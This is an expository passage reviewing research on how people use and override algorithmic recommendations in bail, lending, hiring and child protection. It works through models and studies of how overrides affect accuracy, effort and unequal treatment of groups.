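Changing an algorithm's recommendations can also make officials harsher. Albright describes a study by Hausman in which release rates fell by half after US immigration authorities removed their algorithm's option to recommend release from detention. The algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the option may not explain the whole fall.

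### When better evidence makes people afraid to act

The discussion so far has treated the size of the penalty as fixed, but a legislature or hospital could choose penalties that deter people with bad motives but not those with good ones. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, show that better evidence can make this impossible.

Consider doctors deciding whether to perform a risky operation. Each has a test result, which a court can see later, and a personal judgement based on experience, which nobody can verify. Most want to operate only if the patient will probably benefit. The others want to operate regardless, perhaps because operations pay well. If an operation fails, a court can punish the doctor.

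Suppose 900 of every 1,300 patients would benefit from the operation and 400 would be harmed. A success is worth 1 and a failure is worth −1. The doctors' own judgement is right 75% of the time, independently of the test. At the levels of test accuracy considered here, a doctor should operate unless both the test and her own judgement are unfavourable.

A sensible law would punish failures only when the test was unfavourable. The penalty has to be high enough to stop self-interested doctors from operating when both the test and their own judgement are unfavourable, but low enough that well-meaning doctors still operate when only the test is unfavourable.

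Suppose the chance of success is p and the penalty for failure is F. A well-meaning doctor expects to gain p from operating and lose (1 − p)(1 + F), so she operates if F is no more than p/(1 − p) − 1. A self-interested doctor gains 1 whether or not the operation works and incurs the penalty if it fails, so he operates if 1 is more than (1 − p)F. F must be at least 1/(1 − p) to stop him.

With a test that is right 74% of the time, the well-meaning doctor's chance of success is 0.70 when only the test is unfavourable, and she will operate if the penalty is at most 1.37. When both signs are unfavourable, the chance of success is 0.21, so a penalty of 1.26 is enough to stop the self-interested doctor from operating. A penalty of 1.3 therefore makes both doctors do the right thing.

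Now the test improves to 76%. An unfavourable result is worse news than before, so both doctors expect punishment more often. But the well-meaning doctor also cares about the failure itself, so the largest penalty she will accept falls faster than the penalty needed to stop the other doctor. She will accept at most 1.13, while stopping the other doctor takes 1.24, so any penalty large enough to stop the other doctor is more than she will accept.

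The lawmaker has to choose between letting self-interested doctors operate on everyone and frightening well-meaning doctors out of using their own judgement. If 55% of doctors are well-meaning, the second option is better, but the results are still worse than before:

| Accuracy of the test | Accuracy of the doctor's judgement | Most a well-meaning doctor will risk | Least that stops a self-interested one | Successes minus failures per 1,300 patients |
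|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 75% | 1.37 | 1.26 | 664 |
| 76% | 75% | 1.13 | 1.24 | 627 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.69 | 1.19 | 665 |
| 76% | 80% | 1.84 | 1.18 | 700 |

The third row shows that improving the test does harm only over a limited range. A large enough improvement makes up for the caution it causes, and with a perfect test, a court could punish every failure without deterring any good operations.

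In the last row, the doctors' judgement improves rather than the test. Well-meaning doctors become more confident when they have reason to overrule the test. Self-interested doctors worry more when both signs are bad, because failure is then more likely, and one penalty can again serve both purposes.

These numbers come from a version of the model in which the law fixes the penalty in advance. In the main version, the lawmaker sets only a maximum, and the court punishes a doctor if it thinks the doctor probably had bad motives. More accurate verifiable evidence can still reduce welfare there, but more accurate unverifiable evidence never does. The second result is less general than the first, because better unverifiable evidence can also reduce welfare in some cases if the court asks whether the doctor's evidence was bad instead of whether the doctor's motives were.

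Punishing doctors for being too cautious would not solve the problem. Self-interested doctors are always at least as willing to operate as well-meaning ones. A decision not to operate is therefore, if anything, a sign of good motives, so a court that wants to punish bad motives would have no reason to punish it.

Kuvalekar and colleagues give diagnostic tools and price-comparison software as examples of better information, but their argument applies equally to an algorithm's risk score, which usually stays on file. A loan officer's impression from an interview is much harder to prove. So a bank that buys a slightly better scoring tool may find that its honest officers use their own knowledge less, even if the bank sets its penalties as well as it can.

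### When a better tool makes people stop looking

Blame affects how a person uses her private information, and a tool can also affect whether she collects any. Suppose half of all loan applicants would repay, and a loan officer can predict whether an applicant will repay correctly 80% of the time if she interviews the applicant carefully. She thinks the interview is worth the effort only if it raises her accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. She can also see the output of a tool whose errors are independent of hers.

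If the tool is right 60% of the time, an interview raises her accuracy from 60% to 80%, so she conducts one. If the tool is right 75% of the time, an interview would add only 5 points, so she skips it and follows the tool, and her accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

| Accuracy of the tool | Does she interview? | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 80% |
| 70% | Yes | 80% |
| 75% | No | 75% |
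| 85% | No | 85% |

As with the test in the previous example, a moderate improvement in the tool does harm, and a large one makes up for it. Whether this is harmful overall depends on how we value the officer's effort. If her time is worth 10 points of accuracy to the bank, she is right to stop interviewing. The bank loses only if it values accuracy more, or her effort less, than she does. The problem is therefore a preference bias, but it doesn't affect decisions until the tool is good enough for her to stop interviewing.

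In Athey and colleagues' model, an organisation that wants a person to keep making an effort may do better by investing less in making the AI reliable, or by adopting an AI that may be biased. In the example, a bank offered the 60% tool and the 75% tool at the same price should take the 60% one. An article about the research (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2020) compares the danger that the person stops making an effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

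In a 2022 study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. Some received recommendations from an AI, and he randomly varied how good the AI was. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

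The recruiters did worse with the better tool than with the weaker one, but this doesn't imply that they would have done better with no tool. The effect seems to depend on the job. The radiologists in the earlier experiment took slightly longer with AI help, and AI assistance had only small effects on the fact-checkers' effort. A firm considering a weaker tool to keep its staff alert should first check how much their effort drops with the stronger one.

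## What overrides do in practice

An alert recruiter will sometimes disagree with the AI, and her firm gains only if she tends to be right when she does. She may have information the tool lacks, or she may replace a good prediction with a worse guess. In Xu's model, a reviewer can help or do harm, depending on how good her private information is. Researchers have to measure how good that information is in real courts and offices.

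Judging whether overrides help requires comparing the decisions people make when they can override with the decisions the algorithm would have made about the same cases. Counting the overrides that turn out badly isn't enough. In the first loan example, half of the applicants the officer turned down against the algorithm's advice would have repaid, but the bank still earned more with her than without her.

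### The missing outcomes

This comparison is difficult because, as in Rambachan's study of New York judges, nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants. A judge also releases 800, but she jails 80 people the algorithm recommends releasing and releases 80 it recommends jailing. Of the 720 people she releases in line with the recommendation, 90 miss a hearing or get arrested again, which researchers call misconduct. Another 30 cases of misconduct come from the 80 people she releases against the recommendation. Her misconduct rate is 120 out of 800, or 15%.

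The algorithm's rate depends on how many of the 80 people she jailed would have misbehaved if released. It is 11.25% if none would have and 21.25% if all would have, so her overrides could have done a lot of good or a lot of harm.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) also relies on the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the same as if the algorithm had made the decisions.

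If no judge is that lenient, the researchers extrapolate from the judges who come closest. Suppose the judge in the example, who releases 90% of the people recommended for release, sees misconduct in 12.5% of them. Another judge releases 95% and sees 13.25%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 14%, and the first judge's overrides raised it by one point.

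The researchers also hold the release rate fixed. A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends may see less misconduct by defendants simply because she takes fewer risks, so they compare her with a stricter version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If she ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does and differs only in her threshold, the two misconduct rates will be equal, so any difference comes from how she ranks them.

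### Bail judges and their algorithm

In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues describe 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The report also contained information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges generally decided based on this report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

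The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. At the judges' own release rates, these overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. After adjusting for chance variation, the researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. In the published article, Angelova and colleagues again report the 90% and 10% estimates and describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

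A judge can do worse than releasing the same number of defendants at random if the people she jails are safer than the people she releases. In this city, judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if judges had released everyone, which implies a rate of about 9% among the defendants they jailed. Releasing everyone would still have raised the number who committed misconduct, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

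The comparison with the lottery is less certain than the one with the algorithm, where the 2.4-point loss is almost five times its standard error. The 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0, so the true figure could easily be as high as 15.9%, and the 69% has a standard error of 14.

The results depend on the method. If the researchers had allowed for every possible outcome among jailed defendants and had not used the random assignment, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the extrapolation is usually short, because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed whatever most favoured judges about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm.

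The algorithm was fairly simple, adding up points for things like age and past convictions. When judges were compared with a modern machine-learning model instead, the share who fell short rose to 95%. Simple tools of this kind are far from perfect predictors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that reported scores of 0.64 to 0.73 on a common measure of how well a tool ranks people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

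Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 acts of misconduct a year, worth at least $2.8 million. The city could instead use better predictions to jail fewer people. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and increase earnings and government benefits by about $58 million. This larger figure relies on the less certain estimate of what would happen if judges released everyone.

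All of these judges had the algorithm's scores. The study therefore shows that they did worse than the algorithm alone, but it doesn't test whether they did worse than they would have without the scores.

### What the better judges did differently

Some judges were consistently better than others. If a judge's misconduct rate appeared to be one point above the algorithm's in the first half of her cases, it was on average about 0.7 points above the algorithm's in the second half.

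The estimates for individual judges are too rough to identify which ones are in the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues instead separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm (the weaker judges) from the rest (the stronger judges).

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They did not differ detectably in experience, gender, political affiliation or legal training. Only a law enforcement background mattered, and judges who had one were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

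To find out why the groups differed, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts the original algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The groups therefore used the shared facts in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. Overall, the weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the stronger judges' was 1.5 points below it.

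The weaker judges were harsher than the stronger ones towards defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient than the stronger judges when the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford.

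Weaker judges were also 10 points more likely to require money bail, while stronger judges were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Treatment and supervision may prevent misconduct, so the stronger judges may get better results because they choose better conditions, even if they are no better at predicting who is dangerous. Their discretion would still be valuable, but a court could get some of the same benefit by having the algorithm recommend those conditions.

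Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rate hardly changed. A different judge had usually released that defendant, so the case was no reason for judges to revise their own judgment. Angelova and colleagues attribute the reaction to a belief error, in which a vivid event makes everyone seem more dangerous. Fear of blame could produce the same pattern, because the case also reminds judges what can happen after a release.

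### Overrides that serve other aims

In the city covered by the bail study, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. This is a good answer to the objection that a judge's decisions may look poor when measured by misconduct because she is pursuing other goals. A judge who jails someone for any other reason is departing from her mandate, whether or not she predicts well.

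A judge might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The researchers repeated the analysis with only missed hearings, only new arrests and only violent arrests, with similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also compared judges with the algorithm within groups defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. If judges did badly overall only because they favoured the young, they should do well among young defendants alone. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks can't rule out aims that the data don't record, such as sparing people who care for a relative.

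Sentencing is harder to study because the law gives judges several aims. Angelova and colleagues make this point, citing Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's research on risk scores in Virginia sentencing. If a tool predicts only reoffending, a judge who departs from it may be predicting badly or may be weighing blame, as in the earlier example of the 19-year-old. Researchers could not tell which of these explained the overrides from a rise in reoffending.

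The same problem affects how we interpret low compliance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) cites Stevenson and Doleac among the researchers who found that risk tools rarely produced the large falls in imprisonment predicted in simulations. Researchers mostly attribute this shortfall to judges, who varied widely in how closely they followed the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

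Employers have more than one aim too. The 15 firms in *Discretion in Hiring*, a study of job tests by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, were hiring for low-skilled service jobs. They introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and it increased new workers' tenure by about 15%.

The researchers could not observe how rejected applicants would have done, so they compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who overruled it more often should have ended up with better workers, but their workers left sooner.

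A manager might overrule the test to hire people who work better but leave sooner. Some of the firms also recorded output per hour, and the researchers concluded from these data that this trade-off was unlikely to explain the result. But the firms did not randomly assign managers to overrule the test. Managers who overrule it may also be worse at keeping staff, in which case some of the early departures would have happened whoever they hired. The result also concerns managers who overrule often, so it doesn't show that any particular exception was a mistake.

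### An experiment with adjustable advice

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) let only some participants override an algorithm. They tested whether the power to override made people more willing to use the algorithm and how it affected accuracy.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, describes the study's design. In autumn 2021, the researchers asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. For help, the students could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

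The students chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimates unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. A reviewer is supposed to be most useful when the tool is badly wrong, but the students were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors than those with small ones, and they tended to change them by less when they did.

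The loss of accuracy appeared when the researchers analyzed advice from both sources together. For the algorithm's advice alone, the loss could be due to chance. The students also had only a short profile, so they had little opportunity to add knowledge of their own.

Whether the extra uptake is worth the lost accuracy depends on what people would use instead. In the experiment, the alternative was equally accurate, so choosing the algorithm more often did not improve accuracy. If a tool is instead right 10 percentage points more often than the alternative, raising its use from 66% to 73% of decisions adds 0.7 points to overall accuracy. That gain disappears if people's adjustments lower the accuracy of the tool's advice by more than about one point.

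### Call screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence for overrides comes from Allegheny County's child protection service, where hotline workers see a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. At the highest levels of one kind of risk, the tool shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In an earlier paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the same three researchers, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, used this fault to test whether workers would follow a mistaken score. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared cases in which workers had seen similar scores.

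| Cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All others | About 30% | 15% |

Workers investigated the underestimated cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores, and those investigations much more often led to services for the family. Workers still paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58%.

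Fogliato and colleagues explain in the later paper that the fault did not affect families at random. Families with underestimated scores were riskier than other families with the same correct score, so the workers may have been reacting to dangers that even a correct score would have missed. Either way, they were making good use of information other than the score.

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken flag, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, which suggests that they resisted some false alarms. But the later analysis included only 41 mistaken flags, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Workers seemed more likely to investigate mistakenly flagged cases than similar cases without a flag, and investigations of the flagged cases seemed less likely to lead to services. Needing a supervisor's approval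 may have discouraged workers from closing cases they doubted, much like the form that raised the loan officer's threshold.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that officials had miscalculated by hand. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations but discounted mistakenly harsh ones.

Unlike the students in the experiment, Allegheny's workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records that the tool had read as zeros. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. An ordinary prediction error, in which the inputs are right but the forecast is wrong, leaves no mismatch between the records and the inputs for a worker to notice. The workers' success in overriding faulty scores therefore doesn't show that they could improve on a tool that was working properly.

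The hotline workers may not have recognised the errors. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If hotline workers did the same, a score of 13 would do little damage when mistaken and little good when correct.

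Outcomes are missing here too, because nobody recorded what happened to children in many of the cases that workers closed. Researchers know whether a family was offered services only if workers investigated, and the offer is a social worker's decision, so it measures danger to the child only indirectly.

Still, the fault shows a benefit of human review that would not appear in a study of ordinary cases. Suppose overrides add 2.4 points of misconduct when a tool works, as in the bail study, but prevent 10 points when it breaks down. Overrides then reduce misconduct overall only if the tool is broken in more than about 19% of cases. If breakdowns are much more harmful, overrides can be worthwhile even when breakdowns are far rarer. An institution might also catch such faults more cheaply by checking the tool's inputs.

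### When the human is better alone

According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors, covering more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies, found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone in studies where the AI was better than the people, but brought gains in the other studies. Tasks that involved making decisions tended to show losses, and tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

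The loss is measured against the better of the two, so people with an AI can show a loss and still do better than people without one. The fact-checkers discussed earlier show a loss of one point in this kind of comparison, although seeing the AI's full scores raised their accuracy by more than three points.

The pattern makes sense if people follow advice in some cases and their own judgment in others without knowing which to trust. Their accuracy with advice then falls between their accuracy alone and the AI's. To do better than both, they have to recognise when the AI is wrong, and people who are better at the task may also be better at this. The stronger bail judges fit that explanation, but the meta-analysis can't establish it because the studies it compares differ in many other ways.

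Better models can lead to worse outcomes, as with the recruiters who put in less effort when their AI was good. Wilson and colleagues infer this possibility, but it doesn't follow from the meta-analysis. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, an AI 80% and the two together 74%. If a better AI is right 90% of the time and the combination 80%, the gap between the combination and the AI alone grows from 6 points to 10, even though the combination's decisions have improved. Requiring a human decision now loses more accuracy if the institution could have used the AI alone.

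## Unequal treatment of groups: hiding or showing group information

A reviewer can improve decisions on average and still treat one group worse than another. Many institutions try to prevent unequal treatment by keeping race and gender out of their tools and having a person check the output. But even if the tool and the person each treat two groups equally on their own, combining them can produce a gap between the groups.

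Suppose a bank gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so it wants to approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Its applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, and 70% of each group would repay. The bank's tool doesn't use group membership and is right 75% of the time in both groups. The loan officer has the same goal as the bank, but she wrongly believes that 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay.

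Without the tool, the officer approves everyone, because both of her estimates are above 0.5. If the bank automated its decisions, it would approve the 60% of applicants in each group who score "good". But when the officer uses the tool, a "poor" score lowers her estimate to 0.57 for someone in group A and 0.33 for someone in group B, so she approves all of group A but only 60% of group B.

Her accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%, because applicants with a "poor" score actually have only a 0.44 chance of repaying and she now denies half of them. A bank that tracked only accuracy would consider the tool a success. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy note from Queen's University in Canada, warns that when a gap widens after an organisation adopts a tool, the widening alone doesn't show what caused it. Here the cause is a belief the officer already held, which didn't affect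 her decisions until the tool brought some applicants close to her threshold.

### A prediction that leaves out the group

Gillis and colleagues ask whether a tool should use group membership when a human makes the decision. A *group-blind* tool gives the same prediction for two people who differ only in their group, while a *group-aware* tool makes a separate prediction for each group. The human can see the group either way and overestimates the difference between the groups.

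Suppose a loan officer estimates how much applicants can afford to repay each month. Among applicants who are otherwise alike, the true average is 52 in group A and 48 in group B, a gap of 4. The officer believes the averages are 60 and 40, a gap of 20. The tool calculates its averages from the records of 100 past customers in each group.

The group-blind tool shows about 50 for everyone. This matches what the officer already believed about the two groups combined and contains no information about the difference between them, so she still estimates 60 and 40.

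The group-aware tool shows about 52 for group A and 48 for group B. She combines these figures with her own beliefs, and on average the gap that remains is

(σ² × believed gap + mτ² × true gap) / (σ² + mτ²)

where σ² is the variance between individuals within a group, m is the number of past customers from each group, and τ² is the variance of her prior, which is larger the less sure she is of her beliefs. If σ² is 400 and τ² is 12, she gives the tool's figures a weight of three quarters. Her estimates move to about 54 and 46, and the gap shrinks to 8.

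The last column below shows the average squared distance between the estimate and the true average for the applicant's group.

| Who makes the estimate | Tool | Gap between groups | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | Group-blind | 0 | 6.0 |
| Tool alone | Group-aware | 4 | 4.0 |
| Officer | None | 20 | 64.0 |
| Officer | Group-blind | 20 | 65.1 |
| Officer | Group-aware | 8 | 6.3 |

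If the bank used the tool's estimates directly, leaving out the group would close the gap at a small cost in accuracy. When the officer makes the estimates, leaving it out widens the gap from 8 to 20 and makes her far less accurate. (She does slightly worse with the group-blind tool than with none because she was already right about the overall average, so a sample of past customers only adds noise.)

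Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal is very likely whenever the tool has enough data and the human overestimates the gap. Both the direction and the size of her mistake matter. If the officer believed there was no difference between the groups, the group-blind tool would leave the gap at 0 and the group-aware one would raise it to 3. If she believed in a gap of 5, the group-aware tool would still narrow the gap slightly, but her squared error would be 2.3 instead of 1.4, because separate averages are each based on fewer records and are noisier.

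The model also assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule and is not completely certain of her beliefs. She sees one applicant's prediction at a time, so she can't learn about the groups by comparing the tool's outputs. The past data must also be accurate. If the bank's records understated what group B could afford, leaving out the group might correct an error instead of preserving one.

The officer must also have a belief bias, not a preference bias. An officer who dislikes group B and takes 10 off every estimate for its members would do so whatever the tool showed. Gillis and colleagues expect the result to hold for yes-or-no decisions too, but they don't prove it. They also expect it to apply to close substitutes for group membership, so removing those from a tool could backfire in the same way.

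### An experiment with maths scores

To test the idea, Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 people recruited online to guess how well others had done on six maths questions. The test-takers were 207 men and 189 women from an earlier study. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people, which stood in for an algorithm's prediction.

This average had six versions. It covered all test-takers, those in the same age range, or those with the same age range and education, and each of these was calculated either for men and women together or separately. Each participant judged up to twelve people and earned more for accurate guesses. Participants made 14,248 guesses in total.

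The women had done better than the men. Participants who saw gender-blind averages guessed that the men had done better, though by a smaller margin when the averages took age and education into account. Among participants who saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in guesses was too small to distinguish from zero.

These results weight the profiles to match the real test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had a four-year degree. But when the men and women have the same mix of ages and education, participants with gender-blind averages rated men and women about equally, and those with gender-specific averages rated women higher. The gender information therefore created a gap in this comparison, although it made the guesses more accurate.

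So participants don't seem to have thought that a woman would do worse than a man of the same age and education. They more likely failed to realise that age and education are related to maths scores differently for men and women. The experiment, whose results Gillis and colleagues call preliminary, shows that a mistaken belief can persist when a prediction leaves out group information. But their model assumes a different mistake, in which the human exaggerates the difference between otherwise similar people from different groups.

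### Hiding criminal records from employers

Hiding facts about individuals can also make people rely more on beliefs about groups. "Ban the box" laws in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Supporters often present them as a way to reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. At companies that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43% more afterwards.

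Suppose 10% of applicants from group A and 30% of those from group B have a record, and an employer calls back anyone whose chance of having one is below 20%. If she can ask about records, she calls back 90% of group A and 70% of group B. If she can't, she calls back everyone from group A and nobody from group B. Group B applicants without a record lose their callbacks because they can no longer show that they have none, and those with a record gain nothing.

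This employer's beliefs are accurate, and she doesn't dislike group B. Wrong beliefs make the problem worse. If only 15% of group B had a record but she still believed the figure was 30%, she would call back no one in the group when records were hidden, whereas an employer with accurate beliefs would call everyone.

The officer in Gillis et al. lacks information about groups, while this employer lacks information about individuals. Both can still see or guess an applicant's group, and both give it more weight than they would with fuller information.

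In a research brief, Agan and Starr conclude that ban-the-box laws alone are counterproductive for reducing racial disparities in employment. They suggest that governments could combine these laws with better enforcement of discrimination law or larger tax credits for hiring people with criminal records.

However, callbacks don't always lead to jobs, and studies of the laws' effects on employment disagree. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* describes research by the economist Jennifer Doleac, who found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have a job after the laws took effect. It also describes research by Shoag and Veuger, who found that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women.

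### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

The tools and laws discussed so far only leave information out. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, tested what people do with an AI that openly favours one group. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to solve as many sums as they could in five minutes, and to decide how much to pay back after receiving a loan that tripled in value.

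The researchers used the results to train AIs to predict from personal details who would be a good employee or borrower. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI used neither. The researchers had first tried software designed to correct for bias, but it couldn't handle gender and nationality at the same time.

Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They could see every applicant's gender and nationality, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They were randomly assigned to work with no AI (460), the fair AI (474) or the generic AI (477).

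Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but neither one closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

The professionals' choices favoured women and Germans without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. Human oversight therefore did not prevent discrimination. It probably weakened the discrimination, because the professionals followed the AI only loosely, but the experiment can't confirm this since it had no condition in which the AI chose alone.

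With the fair AI, the bias in favour of women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not. Gillis and colleagues' model would predict that both biases survive, because the fair AI contained no information about either group. The gender result may differ because the researchers showed participants a list of how important each factor was to the AI's output, with gender and nationality marked as irrelevant. Some people may have taken this as evidence that gender didn't affect performance. It is less clear why the list didn't reduce nationality bias. Germans and Italians each said they preferred applicants of their own nationality, and a preference for one's own group may be harder to change than a belief about how well a group performs.

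In the experiment, participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. This finding did not support the worry that a prejudiced person could use a fair AI's neutral grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

A news article from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination. That conclusion is fair for reviewers like these, who had their own preferences but saw no relevant facts that the generic AI lacked, but the experiment doesn't test reviewers who know more than the tool. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

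### Bail judges who override in one direction

Kentucky's lenient bail recommendations applied equally to Black and white defendants with the same score, but judges overrode them more often for Black defendants. Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores therefore widened after Kentucky introduced the recommendations.

Albright's model of blame shows how the same recommendation can affect two groups differently. In the earlier example, a lenient recommendation raised the judge's threshold for requiring money bail from a 12.5% chance of misconduct to 25%. Suppose two defendants have the same score, which implies a 20% chance, but the judge believes the chance is 20% for the white defendant and 28% for the Black defendant. She would require money bail from both without the recommendation, but only from the Black defendant with it.

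In this example, the gap opens because the recommendation helps the white defendant without making the Black defendant worse off. Someone who cares only about how many people avoid money bail would welcome the recommendation, but someone who cares about equal treatment might not.

Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* gives a similar account of the Kentucky findings, in which judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk when the defendant was white. But we can't tell from the overrides alone whether the judges acted on a false belief, prejudice or private information.

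Differences between judges can also create a gap between groups even if each judge treats them equally. Suppose one judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants and gives 60% of each group lenient bail. Another sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants and gives it to 30% of each group. Overall, 54% of white defendants and 36% of Black defendants get lenient bail. If only the first judge followed a recommendation for lenient bail, the gap would widen.

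### Child protection workers who narrow the gap

The discretion of Allegheny County's hotline workers seemed to have the opposite effect. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reported that the workers narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from 20 percentage points to 9.

The county then sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the same question, obtained these figures:

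| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The reduction from 20 points to 9, or from 17.9 to 7.1 in the new data, is relative to a hypothetical system in which every child with a high score gets an investigation. The county never used that system, and the actual gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool.

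The hypothetical system would also have investigated more children, which by itself could make the gap larger. But the ratio between the two rates would also have been higher. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to face an investigation under the tool alone, compared with 16% more likely under workers who had the tool.

The original study also found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now think they can't tell from the data which is more accurate.

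The workers may have narrowed the gap by ignoring information they considered irrelevant. A blog post by the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought that a prison term ten years earlier had nothing to do with the family's present situation.

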